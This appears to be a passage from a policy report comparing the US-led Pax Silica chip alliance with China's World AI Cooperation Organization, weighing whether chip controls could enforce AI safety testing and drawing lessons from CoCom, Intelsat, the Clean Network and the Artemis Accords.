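### Could a chip coalition enforce safety rules?

Chips for Peace and the certification proposal both rest on the idea that governments which control access to AI technology can make others follow safety rules. Some of the means already exist. BIS attaches conditions to chip licences, and its November rule gives exporters a reason to find out who is using large data centres. According to Middle East AI News, the UAE has proposed a platform for Pax Silica that would verify where American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Commerce could require a Qatari data centre to refuse very large training runs unless the developer agreed to let independent evaluators test the finished model before release. Officials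 could check compliance partly with the customer records they already demand.

Partner countries could also press for such rules. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, an essay that favours the coalition, notes that American labs depend heavily on these countries for their chips. The Dutch government wants mandatory testing and has bargaining power, though it is already using much of its influence to protect ASML. For the members that signed the September call, a testing rule would add little to C, the cost of alignment in the joining condition, because they have already asked for one.

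The United States, which leads the alliances, is the main obstacle to rules for AI systems within them. It has not asked its partners to test models, and at home it relies mostly on voluntary commitments. The Euronews headline *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) is a little harsh now, since six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, though no law required them to. Washington sees regulation as a handicap in a race with China, so it is unlikely to impose more of it through an alliance designed to win that race.

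Export controls also do not cover the most important models. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and an American company training a model in Texas needs no export licence for its chips. A safety condition on exports would therefore bind a developer in Doha but not its larger American competitors. Only American law could bind those competitors, and once Congress had passed such a law, extending its requirements to partners through chip licences would be fairly simple.

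China's absence is a more lasting problem, but it affects some rules more than others. A few weeks of testing before release would only slightly reduce the lead of members' companies, and would be worth doing even if Chinese companies did not do the same. A long pause in training would be much harder to sustain without China, because Chinese developers could catch up and publish open-weight models. China has included safety among the aims of its own AI organisation, but that gives American officials no way to check what a Chinese lab is doing.

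The United Kingdom may be best placed to connect the two efforts. It has signed both Pax Silica declarations and coordinates the testing network this year. Stanciuc notes that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency. But Burnham did not sign the September call for mandatory testing, so it is unclear whether he would ask Washington to make testing a condition of access to chips.

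## China's alternative: the World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, more than four months before the first governments signed the Pax Silica declaration. The two now compete for some of the same members, although WAICO did not begin as a reply to Pax Silica. WAICO's founding text is a treaty, and it will have a permanent headquarters in Shanghai. So far, China asks much less of WAICO's members than the United States asks of its partners.

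### From a 2023 initiative to a treaty

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping presented in October 2023 and China (2025) later submitted to a United Nations panel on science and technology. In the initiative, China asks governments to give development and security equal weight and to agree on open and fair governance through dialogue. China also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

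The institution China went on to found is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes. This was probably quicker than creating a UN body, which the United States could have obstructed because it rejects global governance of AI.

China proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), which presents it as a response to the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, which want to close the gap in digital technology. Xi raised the subject with Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. Preparations were still under way on 17 June 2026, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Governments signed the agreement on 16 July, and Xi announced the organisation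 the next day at the World AI Conference.

### What the agreement obliges members to do

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), in its account of the signing ceremony, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes "beneficial, safe and fair" AI. Yicai's *World AI Cooperation Organization to Focus on Three Areas of Work* (2026, in Chinese) reports that the agreement also covers functions, structure, decision-making and membership. Neither account gives the voting rule, the budget's source or the number of ratifications needed for the agreement to take effect. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance after the July signings.

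Those missing rules matter a lot to small members. China also founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has about 26% of the votes, enough to block any decision that requires a three-quarters majority. If each WAICO member had one vote, China would have less than 3% of the votes. But it could still steer the organisation if it paid most of the budget and supplied most of the staff.

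Under international law, a government that has signed a treaty should not undermine it while deciding whether to ratify, but the main duties apply only to countries that have ratified, and only once the treaty is in force. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, in a one-sentence *Decision on Ratifying the Agreement on the Establishment of the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026, in Chinese). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was the first country to ratify. According to Xinhua's *Foreign Ministry Welcomes More Countries to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026, in Chinese), he also said that the organisation had 38 founding members and was still in preparation. The agreement may therefore not bind anyone yet.

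Even when it does, the known duties are light. Yicai reports that members remain free to cooperate with third parties and that joining will not put "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. The official accounts mention no duty to restrict exports, drop suppliers or test models before release. Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States, by comparison, commits it to follow export controls that Washington sets on its own. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some constraints later, and most international organisations at least require members to contribute to the budget.

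WAICO's planned work falls into three areas:

- **capacity building**, through training, joint research, technical cooperation and exchanges on policy;
- **matching supply with demand**, so that a member that needs a particular technology can find one that offers it, along with industrial cooperation and open-source projects;
- **support for the UN**, including the Global Digital Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals.

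The last area sets China against Helberg, who wants Pax Silica to shape an alternative to the Global Digital Compact.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of mainly post-Soviet communications authorities, describes another important function of the organisation, harmonising technical standards so that AI systems from different suppliers work together. This could save a small country money, because its hospitals could replace one supplier's software without rebuilding everything connected to it. It could also favour Chinese companies if the common standards copied those companies' existing products. The outcome will depend on who drafts the standards and whether any company can use them freely.

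| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Treaty, subject to ratification | Political declaration without legal force |
| Size | 38 founding members by 9 November 2026 | 25 signatories, including the EU |
| Institutions | Headquarters in Shanghai, other details unsettled | No secretariat; ten signatories plan working groups |
| Dealings with the rival | Members may cooperate with anyone | Networks free from control by "countries of concern", in the December 2025 text |
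| Rules for AI systems | Aim of safe and fair AI, no known tests | "Trustworthy" systems, undefined |

### The founding members

Twenty-nine countries signed on 16 July. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters count of six named countries in Europe and Latin America, ten in Africa and twelve in Asia. That makes 28, so Reuters probably left China out of the Asian group. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). One more had joined by 9 November.

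| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and five others | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Cameroon, Ethiopia and eight others | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

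The table names 24 of the 38 founders, and SESEC's annex has the full list after the July signings. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), describes the first 29 as countries of the Global South. That description fits most of them but fits Russia, Belarus and Serbia poorly.

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have made it choose between them. Two other WAICO founders, Brazil and Indonesia, are among the five countries for which BIS introduced chip licences in November. Their WAICO membership is probably not the reason, because the same rule covers Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica.

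No named founder except China controls a chokepoint in making advanced chips. WAICO therefore cannot deny chips to anyone, and China gains little technology from the other members. But China can gain customers for its products and support for its positions in the UN and in standards bodies.

### Training, cooperation centres and weather warnings

Xi made the most specific offers in his speech on 17 July. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), he promised that China would do the following over five years:

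- provide 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries;
- set up centres for applying AI with six groups of states, namely ASEAN (the Association of Southeast Asian Nations), the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS;
- promote the use of Mazu, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather, in 30 countries.

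Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places over five years, or 1,000 a year, so a typical country would get fewer than ten a year. That could train most of a small meteorological service's AI staff, but it would do little for a country's workforce. If China instead divided the places equally among the other 37 founders, each would get about 27 a year. The Peace Corps plans to send up to 5,000 technology volunteers abroad, so the two programmes would involve similar numbers of people, though a volunteer who stays for a year or two may achieve more than a short course.

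These are China's own promises and do not depend on WAICO membership. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that China plans to deliver the training through the cooperation centres. The centres' partners include many countries that have not signed the agreement. The Philippines, for instance, is a Pax Silica member but also belongs to ASEAN, so its officials could presumably attend a China–ASEAN course.

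Mazu is the most tangible of the offers, because a country on a cyclone-prone coast could use earlier warnings whether or not it ever builds an AI industry. Like any such system, it would be worth more if local forecasters could run and correct it themselves. A government that relied on Chinese engineers for updates could lose that support if relations with Beijing worsened.

### Chinese models need no membership

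China's main attraction may be the open-weight models published by Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which WAICO does not control. A hospital or start-up can adapt these models to a local language. In the joining condition set out earlier, A, the value of access that outsiders lack, is then almost zero, because Americans and Ethiopians can download the same files. L, the harm from losing access, is also fairly low, because users keep the copies they already have.

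Estimates of how widely people use these models depend heavily on what researchers can observe. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put DeepSeek's market share at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and estimated that Africans used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. The estimates use anonymised data from Microsoft's own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. They are about a year old, and Microsoft sells a competing chatbot. All three countries joined WAICO after DeepSeek was already widely used there, and the leading American chatbots are not officially available in them.

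Such data can miss models that organisations download and run privately. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) counted downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of the total over a year, slightly more than American developers. But one company's servers may download the same model many times, and the worldwide total does not show how many users are in developing countries.

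Chinese hardware is a weaker inducement. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to customers in China. Huawei has probably increased production since then, but Chinese developers also need more chips. According to an often-repeated estimate, Huawei built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks. That is a poor guide to its position in AI chips, but Huawei does have an advantage because many African telecoms companies already know its engineers and buy its equipment.

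China also has few chips to export alongside its free models. A ministry can download a large Chinese model at no cost but may still need Nvidia processors to run it well. Unless China can export more chips, wider use of its models will sometimes increase demand for American hardware.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers installing restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely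 exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

The effect on a WAICO member would depend on how it used the technology. Take an Ethiopian health ministry that wants an AI system to read patient records:

1. If it uses a Chinese model over the internet, the draft does not affect it, but the records leave the country.
2. If it downloads an open-weight model that is already public, it can keep the records at home and needs no licence.
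3. If it hires a Chinese company to install a restricted, unpublished model on Ethiopian servers, the company needs permission from Beijing.

The controls would therefore matter most to governments that want both a leading model and control over their own data. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. This registration already lets officials see who is buying what.

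The draft protects models that are already public and leaves online services alone, so it is not quite fair to call it a betrayal of Xi's promise of access. China also has an ordinary security reason for wanting to know where its most capable systems go, as the United States does. But the draft would give Beijing a power over future models that it has mostly not used until now. Even with simpler licensing, officials could delay the release of a new open-weight model or approve installations faster in friendly countries. If they favoured WAICO members in this way, membership would offer a real club good for the first time, but WAICO would also look more like the American arrangements that Beijing criticises.

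### Is WAICO a "small circle" too?

Chinese criticism of Pax Silica is partly about fairness and partly about economic harm. Science and Technology Daily attacked the San Francisco Declaration, arguing that excluding China would slow innovation and make the members' own companies lose markets, because AI depends on shared open-source work and an international division of labour. The argument about lost markets has some merit, as the experience of ASML and Nvidia shows, though ASML's sales to China rose after the first Dutch controls. But China also uses exclusion, most obviously through its rare-earth licences.

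The newspaper also objects to a few countries defining AI governance for everyone. WAICO is more open than Pax Silica. Guo invited more countries to join, and there is no sign that it bars governments that use American chips or are allied with the United States.

WAICO is nevertheless centred on China, which proposed the organisation, hosts it and ratified the agreement first. China also offers the training places, the application centres and Mazu, and it is the only founder whose companies build models close to the frontier. If the other members deal mainly with Beijing and rarely with each other, WAICO will have the same hub-and-spoke structure as Pax Silica. *China's WAICO Initiative*, from the Turkish think tank ANKASAM, is more hopeful, suggesting that WAICO could develop from one-way cooperation into a multilateral platform as membership grows. Growth alone probably wouldn't be enough,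 because thirty more countries that joined for Chinese training would leave China just as central. Better evidence of change would be, for example, a Brazilian director or a research centre that Indonesia funded and ran.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and argued that a handful of countries or companies should not govern AI. His presence gave the organisation prestige, but WAICO is not part of the UN, which created its own scientific panel and governance dialogue on AI in 2025. His argument would also count against WAICO if China ends up making most of its decisions. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said that WAICO could become a leading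 institution in shaping the future of AI.

Western and Ukrainian observers are more doubtful about China's motives. *Beijing Offers Countries of the Global South an Alternative to Western AI Standards* (2026), from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, describes WAICO as a tool for uniting developing countries around China's vision of AI governance. Ukraine has its own reasons for distrust, since Russia is a founding member, but Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, also sees an ambition to lead on standards and infrastructure. Xi has openly said that he wants to unite the international community on AI governance, so the disagreement is largely about whether smaller countries would be freer under Chinese leadership than under American leadership.

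The same Ukrainian assessment notes that representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations came to the Shanghai meetings. Many evidently wanted to listen without signing that week. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly, mostly in the Global South. Recruiting members should be fairly easy because membership carries so few known duties. Getting them to ratify the agreement, fund the organisation and adopt common standards will be harder. By 9 November, Beijing had announced only its own ratification.

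## Comparison with earlier technology alliances

Pax Silica and WAICO are too new to show whether such groups last, but the United States has organised countries around technology since 1949. CoCom restricted exports of strategic goods to communist countries for 44 years, and Intelsat ran a shared satellite system for 37 years. The Clean Network, a campaign against Chinese telecoms equipment, lasted less than a year under that name. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring space, are still gaining signatories after six years.

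### CoCom's common lists

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris on 1 January 1950, with the United States and six Western European countries as members. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan and Australia. CoCom had no treaty, and the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) doubts that the members ever put their agreement in writing. They also kept their work secret, partly because publicity or conflicts with domestic law might have forced some governments to leave.

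CoCom had three lists, which covered weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers. Members agreed the lists unanimously and applied them through their own export laws. Exceptions worked as follows:

1. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item to Poland, for example, asked its own government.
2. If the government supported the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception.
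3. The other members reviewed the request, and any one of them could block it.
4. CoCom aimed to decide within 18 days, but American officials often took much longer.

The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and shrank to 118 by July 1958. Members rarely vetoed requests for exceptions. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests and refused 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. The United States also made more than a third of the requests, because American companies led the world in computers. The controls may still have deterred other sales, since companies had little reason to apply if they expected a refusal. French officials suspected commercial motives, complaining that a member could block a rival's sale until its own industry had caught up.

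At first Washington could put a lot of pressure on its CoCom partners. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. A US law, the Battle Act, provided for ending aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, but no president ever used it to cut off aid. CoCom survived because members had their own reasons to keep it. West German officials did not want strategic technology to reach the Soviet bloc, and the Japanese government could point to the embargo list if Moscow or Beijing pressed it to sell ships or aircraft. The Germans also thought that making CoCom a formal organisation would probably destroy it, because France and others would refuse to acknowledge it publicly.

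### The Toshiba–Kongsberg breach

In 1981 a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB bought four huge milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computers that controlled them. A shipyard in Leningrad used the machines to make smoother submarine propellers, which are quieter and so harder to detect.

King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) explains how the companies got round the rules. CoCom members banned sales of machine tools with three or more independently controlled axes. The machines in this sale had nine, but Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that they had two, and Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computers were for the simpler model. CoCom's unanimity rule did not prevent the sale, because neither government knew there was anything to refer to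 CoCom in Paris. By one account, the sale came to light when an employee of the small Japanese trading company that had arranged it contacted CoCom.

CoCom could not impose penalties itself, so national governments did. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. The US Congress added its own sanctions in 1988. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy vary widely, from $1 billion to $100 billion.

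After the scandal, members tried to enforce their controls more evenly. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes a working group, set up in January 1988, that defined what an effective licensing system needed. Members promised to meet the whole standard by April 1991. The United States also offered easier licensing to outsiders that adopted similar controls, and Switzerland and Finland received nearly the same treatment as CoCom members. But CoCom as a whole offered outsiders no economic benefit for cooperating and imposed no real penalty for refusing.

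It is hard to measure how much CoCom slowed Soviet technology, because the Soviet economy had many other weaknesses. Members closed it on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

### Intelsat's shrinking American majority

Unlike CoCom, which was meant to withhold technology, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat) was meant to share it. In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone. Forethought attributes the decision to bring in other countries mainly to the Cold War. American leaders wanted a quick success in space and more influence in developing countries, and they needed other governments' consent for ground stations anyway. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, which represented the United States in Intelsat and managed the satellites.

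Members owned the system in proportion to their investment and had votes to match. The 1964 agreement, printed in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave Comsat 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Comsat could therefore win ordinary votes alone, though it could not hold a valid meeting alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the choice of satellite, needed at least 12.5 percentage points on top of the largest member's share. With the original shares, this meant that:

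- Comsat needed 73.5% in all, so British support, which took it to 69.4%, was not enough;
- Comsat, Britain and France could act together, with 75.5%;
- on some matters the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days of deadlock, and Comsat could then win with Canada (3.75), Australia (2.75) and Japan (2.0) even if every European member objected.

In return for their money, members received a share of the revenue, free use of inventions from the joint work and a chance for their companies to win contracts. A member that was three months late with a payment lost its rights until it paid.

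Comsat's share fell as other countries invested, but the 1964 agreement limited newcomers to 17% in total, which kept Comsat's share from falling below about 50.6%. The American government had accepted from the start that members would renegotiate these terms. The new treaty, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect in 1973. It tied each member's share to its use of the satellites and capped each board governor's vote at 40% of the total. The United States also lost its veto, because a proposal could pass if all but three governors supported it, whatever their shares. The American governor therefore needed at least three others to block a proposal. Intelsat's own staff had taken over management from Comsat by 1979. In 1996 GAO, Congress's auditing office, put Comsat's share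 at 19%, still the largest.

Intelsat did what its founders wanted. Its satellites covered every inhabited continent by 1969, and its Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small. By 1999 Intelsat had 143 member countries but was losing its special position. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999), one American competitor, PanAmSat, already operated 19 satellites, the same number as Intelsat. The committee proposed barring Intelsat from selling directly to American customers until it became a private company. Congress passed a version of the bill in 2000, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001. Although the United States could no longer outvote the other members, it still controlled access to the most valuable market.

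### The Clean Network and Huawei

The Clean Network is the closest precedent for the clause on trusted networks in Pax Silica's founding declaration. Governments and companies were to use only trusted suppliers for mobile networks, app stores, cloud services and undersea cables, which in practice meant avoiding Huawei and other Chinese companies. Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, announced it in August 2020, building on an earlier programme for 5G. Keith Krach, who ran the Clean Network, held the State Department post that Jacob Helberg now holds under a different title.

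The US Clean Network initiative had no single text for governments to sign. Some had already signed declarations or memorandums on 5G security with the United States, while others only endorsed the initiative's principles. The State Department claimed more than 50 countries as members, but their later policies on Huawei varied widely.

| Country | What it promised | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Joint declaration on 5G, 2019 | Passed a law in 2020 requiring approval for network equipment |
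| Romania | Memorandum on 5G, 2019 | Passed a law in 2021 requiring approval for 5G suppliers |
| Poland | Joint declaration on 5G, 2019 | Spent more than five years debating a law on high-risk suppliers |
| Brazil | Endorsed the principles, November 2020 | Let phone companies use Huawei in public 5G networks in 2021 |
| Serbia | Agreed at the White House in September 2020 to remove untrusted 5G suppliers | Hosted the opening of a Huawei innovation centre later that month |

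The State Department had counted nearly all EU members as "clean". In June 2023 the European Commission found that only ten of the 27 had used their legal powers to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers. Some of those ten might well have acted even without the Clean Network, since the EU had recommended similar steps in January 2020.

American export controls probably had more effect than the declarations. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials concluded they could no longer be confident in the security of Huawei's future equipment. In July, a month before Pompeo's announcement, the British government ordered phone companies to remove the company's equipment from their 5G networks.

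The Biden administration dropped the Clean Network name in 2021, though American diplomats kept warning partners about Huawei. The campaign had no members' meetings, budget or benefits to give other governments a reason to keep it going.

### The Artemis Accords

The Artemis Accords contain ten legally non-binding principles for civil space exploration, such as helping astronauts in distress, sharing scientific data and keeping missions from interfering with one another. Eight countries signed in October 2020. SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026) notes that the principles apply only to governments' civil activities, not to companies or national security.

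The Artemis Accords have grown quickly. The fiftieth country signed in December 2024, according to AIP's *US Artemis Accords Hit 50 Signatories in 2024* (2024), and Uzbekistan became the 77th in October 2026, according to Shaw's *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (2026). Their open membership explains this growth. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026), any country may sign, even one with no space programme, and signatories need not take part in Artemis, the American programme to return people to the Moon.

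Signing the Artemis Accords does not give a country a place in the Artemis programme. Canada, a founding signatory, had an astronaut on the Artemis II flight around the Moon in 2026, but it secured the seat through a separate agreement on a lunar space station. Pax Silica likewise leaves the valuable terms to bilateral deals.

The Accords have led to some practical work. Signatories hold an annual workshop, and NASA (2026) describes the fourth, in Lima in May. They have also agreed which mission data to share to avoid interference on the Moon, according to ISS Tracker's *Latvia joins the Artemis Accords* (2026). Cooperation will be harder when two countries want the same landing site or deposit of ice.

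China has not signed the Artemis Accords, and it is planning a lunar base with Russia. Some countries have joined both camps. Thailand and Senegal signed the Accords and also agreed to take part in the Chinese-led project. Serbia signed the Accords in July 2026, the same week it signed the WAICO agreement.

### Six other groups

Several other arrangements cover parts of the same ground as Pax Silica:

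- The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and is still running, but its 42 members include Russia, which can block changes to the control lists, so governments increasingly coordinate new controls outside it.
- Chip 4, which the United States proposed to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in 2022, held a few meetings of officials and appears to be dormant.
- The Minerals Security Partnership began in 2022 to direct investment to mines and refineries, and the United States replaced it in February 2026 with the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement (FORGE).
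- The US–EU Trade and Technology Council held six ministerial meetings between 2021 and 2024 and has been inactive since President Trump returned to office.
- The Quad, made up of the United States, Australia, India and Japan, remains a diplomatic forum and added a critical-minerals initiative in 2025, although India did not host the leaders' summit planned for that year.
- AUKUS Pillar II, under which Australia, Britain and the United States develop military technology together, including AI, continues after a Pentagon review in 2025.

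| Arrangement | Legal force | Permanent staff | Decision rule | Benefit reserved for members | Penalty for breach | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1950–1994 | None | Small secretariat | Unanimity | Easier US licensing, later shared with some outsiders | National penalties only | Refused 31 of 1,087 exceptions in 1977 |
| Intelsat, 1964–2001 | Treaty | Comsat, then its own staff | Weighted votes | Ownership, revenue, inventions | Suspension for not paying | Global coverage in five years |
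| Clean Network, 2020–2021 | None | None | None | None | None | Ten of 27 EU members had restricted suppliers by 2023 |
| Artemis Accords, 2020– | None | None | No voting rule | None guaranteed | None | 77 signatories, agreed data to share |
| Wassenaar, 1996– | None | Small secretariat | Consensus | Information on exports | None | Common lists, uneven enforcement |
| Chip 4, 2022– | None | None | None known | None known | None | No published agreement |
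| Minerals Security Partnership and FORGE, 2022– | None | None known | Agreement among partners | Help in financing projects | None | FORGE too new to judge |
| Trade and Technology Council, 2021–2024 | None | None | Agreement of both sides | Early consultation | None | Coordinated export controls on Russia in 2022 |
| Quad, in its present form since 2017 | None | None | Consensus | Joint projects | None | No clear measure for technology |
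| AUKUS Pillar II, 2021– | Political agreement backed by national laws | National officials | Agreement of all three | Many defence exports need no licence | Penalties under national law | Licence exemption since 2024 |
| Pax Silica, 2025– | None | None | None | None guaranteed | None | 25 signatories |
| WAICO, 2026– | Treaty, perhaps not yet in force | Planned in Shanghai | Not published | None known | Not published | 38 founding members |

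### Which groups lasted

Countries can cooperate for a long time without a treaty. CoCom had no legal force, yet it lasted through several American presidencies, and West German officials thought its informality helped keep it going. So Pax Silica's lack of a treaty does not by itself mean it will fail.

CoCom and Intelsat both involved regular work that members cared about. CoCom's delegates met every week to decide on actual sales, and Intelsat ran satellites that members used and partly owned. The Clean Network gave governments nothing to do together after they endorsed it. Pax Silica may or may not give its members regular work. The five working groups planned in the San Francisco Declaration might provide it, as might a cargo-tracking system that customs officers used every day.

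Both older organisations also limited what the United States could do without its partners. CoCom gave every member a veto. Intelsat's members went further and replaced American control with weaker American influence, on terms agreed in advance. Such rules lower the chance that the lead state withdraws access (p in the joining condition), and Pax Silica has no comparable rules.

The United States also tried to impose controls beyond those its allies had agreed to. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended American export controls to American companies' European subsidiaries and licensees that were supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The British, French, West German and Italian governments told or encouraged their companies to fulfil the contracts anyway, and Reagan lifted the measures in November. This precedent suggests that the MATCH Act could meet similar resistance, although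 ASML depends so much on American parts that the Netherlands would find it harder to resist today.

Pax Silica also covers much more than its predecessors did. The Atlantic Council sees an advantage in bringing every layer of AI into one initiative, because earlier programmes treated some countries as preferred partners for one layer and second-best for another. But CoCom and Intelsat each had one main task, and members could tell whether it was being done. That is harder to judge in a programme as broad as Pax Silica.

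An alliance can also last without being effective. The Wassenaar Arrangement has lasted for 30 years but struggles to update its control lists. CoCom and Intelsat were both long-lived, but two examples are weak evidence for general rules, especially since the Cold War helped hold both together. CoCom closed soon after the Cold War ended, and Forethought thinks the end of the Cold War also weakened American support for Intelsat.

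### Where AI is different

Governments had much more control over satellites than they have over AI. Most of Intelsat's foreign owners were originally state telecoms bodies, so the organizations that voted on the system were also its main customers. Private companies own today's leading AI models and design the chips, and their interests can put a lead state at odds with its partners. The Elcano Royal Institute interprets the US decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China as a concession to the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A government that joins an AI alliance therefore has to consider American companies' interests as well as the president's promises.

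Allies today are in a stronger position than Intelsat's smaller members were in one respect. In the 1960s, European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system but realised they lacked the technology. The Netherlands and Taiwan now control parts of the supply chain that the United States cannot do without, so they could ask for much more.

Software is also much harder to control than the goods on CoCom's lists. The Soviet Union obtained Toshiba Machine's first four milling machines even though each weighed more than 220 tonnes, and a model's weights are far easier to move because a thief can copy them over the internet. A country that leaves an AI alliance also keeps the models it has downloaded, whereas a suspended Intelsat member risked losing its use of the satellites. CoCom and Intelsat are therefore more useful precedents for governing chips and data centres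 than for governing models.

The biggest difference is probably trade. CoCom's members could give up many sales to the Soviet bloc without much harm to their economies, especially in the early years. China is the largest trading partner of Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, all founding members of Pax Silica. It can also retaliate in ways the Soviet Union could not, such as through its controls on rare-earth exports.

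Countries can maintain common export controls while trading heavily with the countries they target. CoCom lasted for decades after its members' trade with the Eastern bloc had exceeded the aid they received from the United States, and Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking tools in 2023 despite their sales to China. But heavy trade makes a long list of banned goods much more expensive for members, which gives them a reason to keep the list short. CoCom's list shrank by more than half within seven years of its peak, even though its members had far less trade to lose than allies do today.

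## How developing states respond

Most developing states buy advanced technology, and many want to keep buying it from both the United States and China. This differs from the position of CoCom's members, which made such technology and worried about losing customers. About 70% of developing states have joined neither Pax Silica nor WAICO.

### Who has joined which group

The count depends on which states are considered "developing". Here the term means UN members that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) does not class as advanced economies, about 155 of the 193. This includes China, Russia and some rich countries, such as Qatar and the UAE, but excludes Singapore, South Korea and Israel. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) lists Pax Silica's members as of July 2026, and SESEC lists WAICO's.

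| Developing states in | On 16 July 2026 | After eight more joined WAICO on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica only | 9 | 9 |
| WAICO only, including China | 28 | 36 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | about 117 | about 109 |

The nine states only in Pax Silica are Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, India, Panama, the Philippines, Qatar and the UAE. Kazakhstan is the only state in both. Starr's list has 24 names, including the European Union, while ITIF counted 25 in August. Some later lists add Italy, Paraguay and Portugal to Starr's 24, for a total of 27. Of those three, only Paraguay would change the table.

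Singapore may be WAICO's 38th member, but this is unconfirmed. It was considering an invitation in September, and at least one public list now places it in both groups.

Thirteen African states have joined WAICO and none has joined Pax Silica. In Latin America and the Caribbean, each group has five members. Seven of ASEAN's eleven members are in WAICO, and Thailand and Timor-Leste are in neither group.

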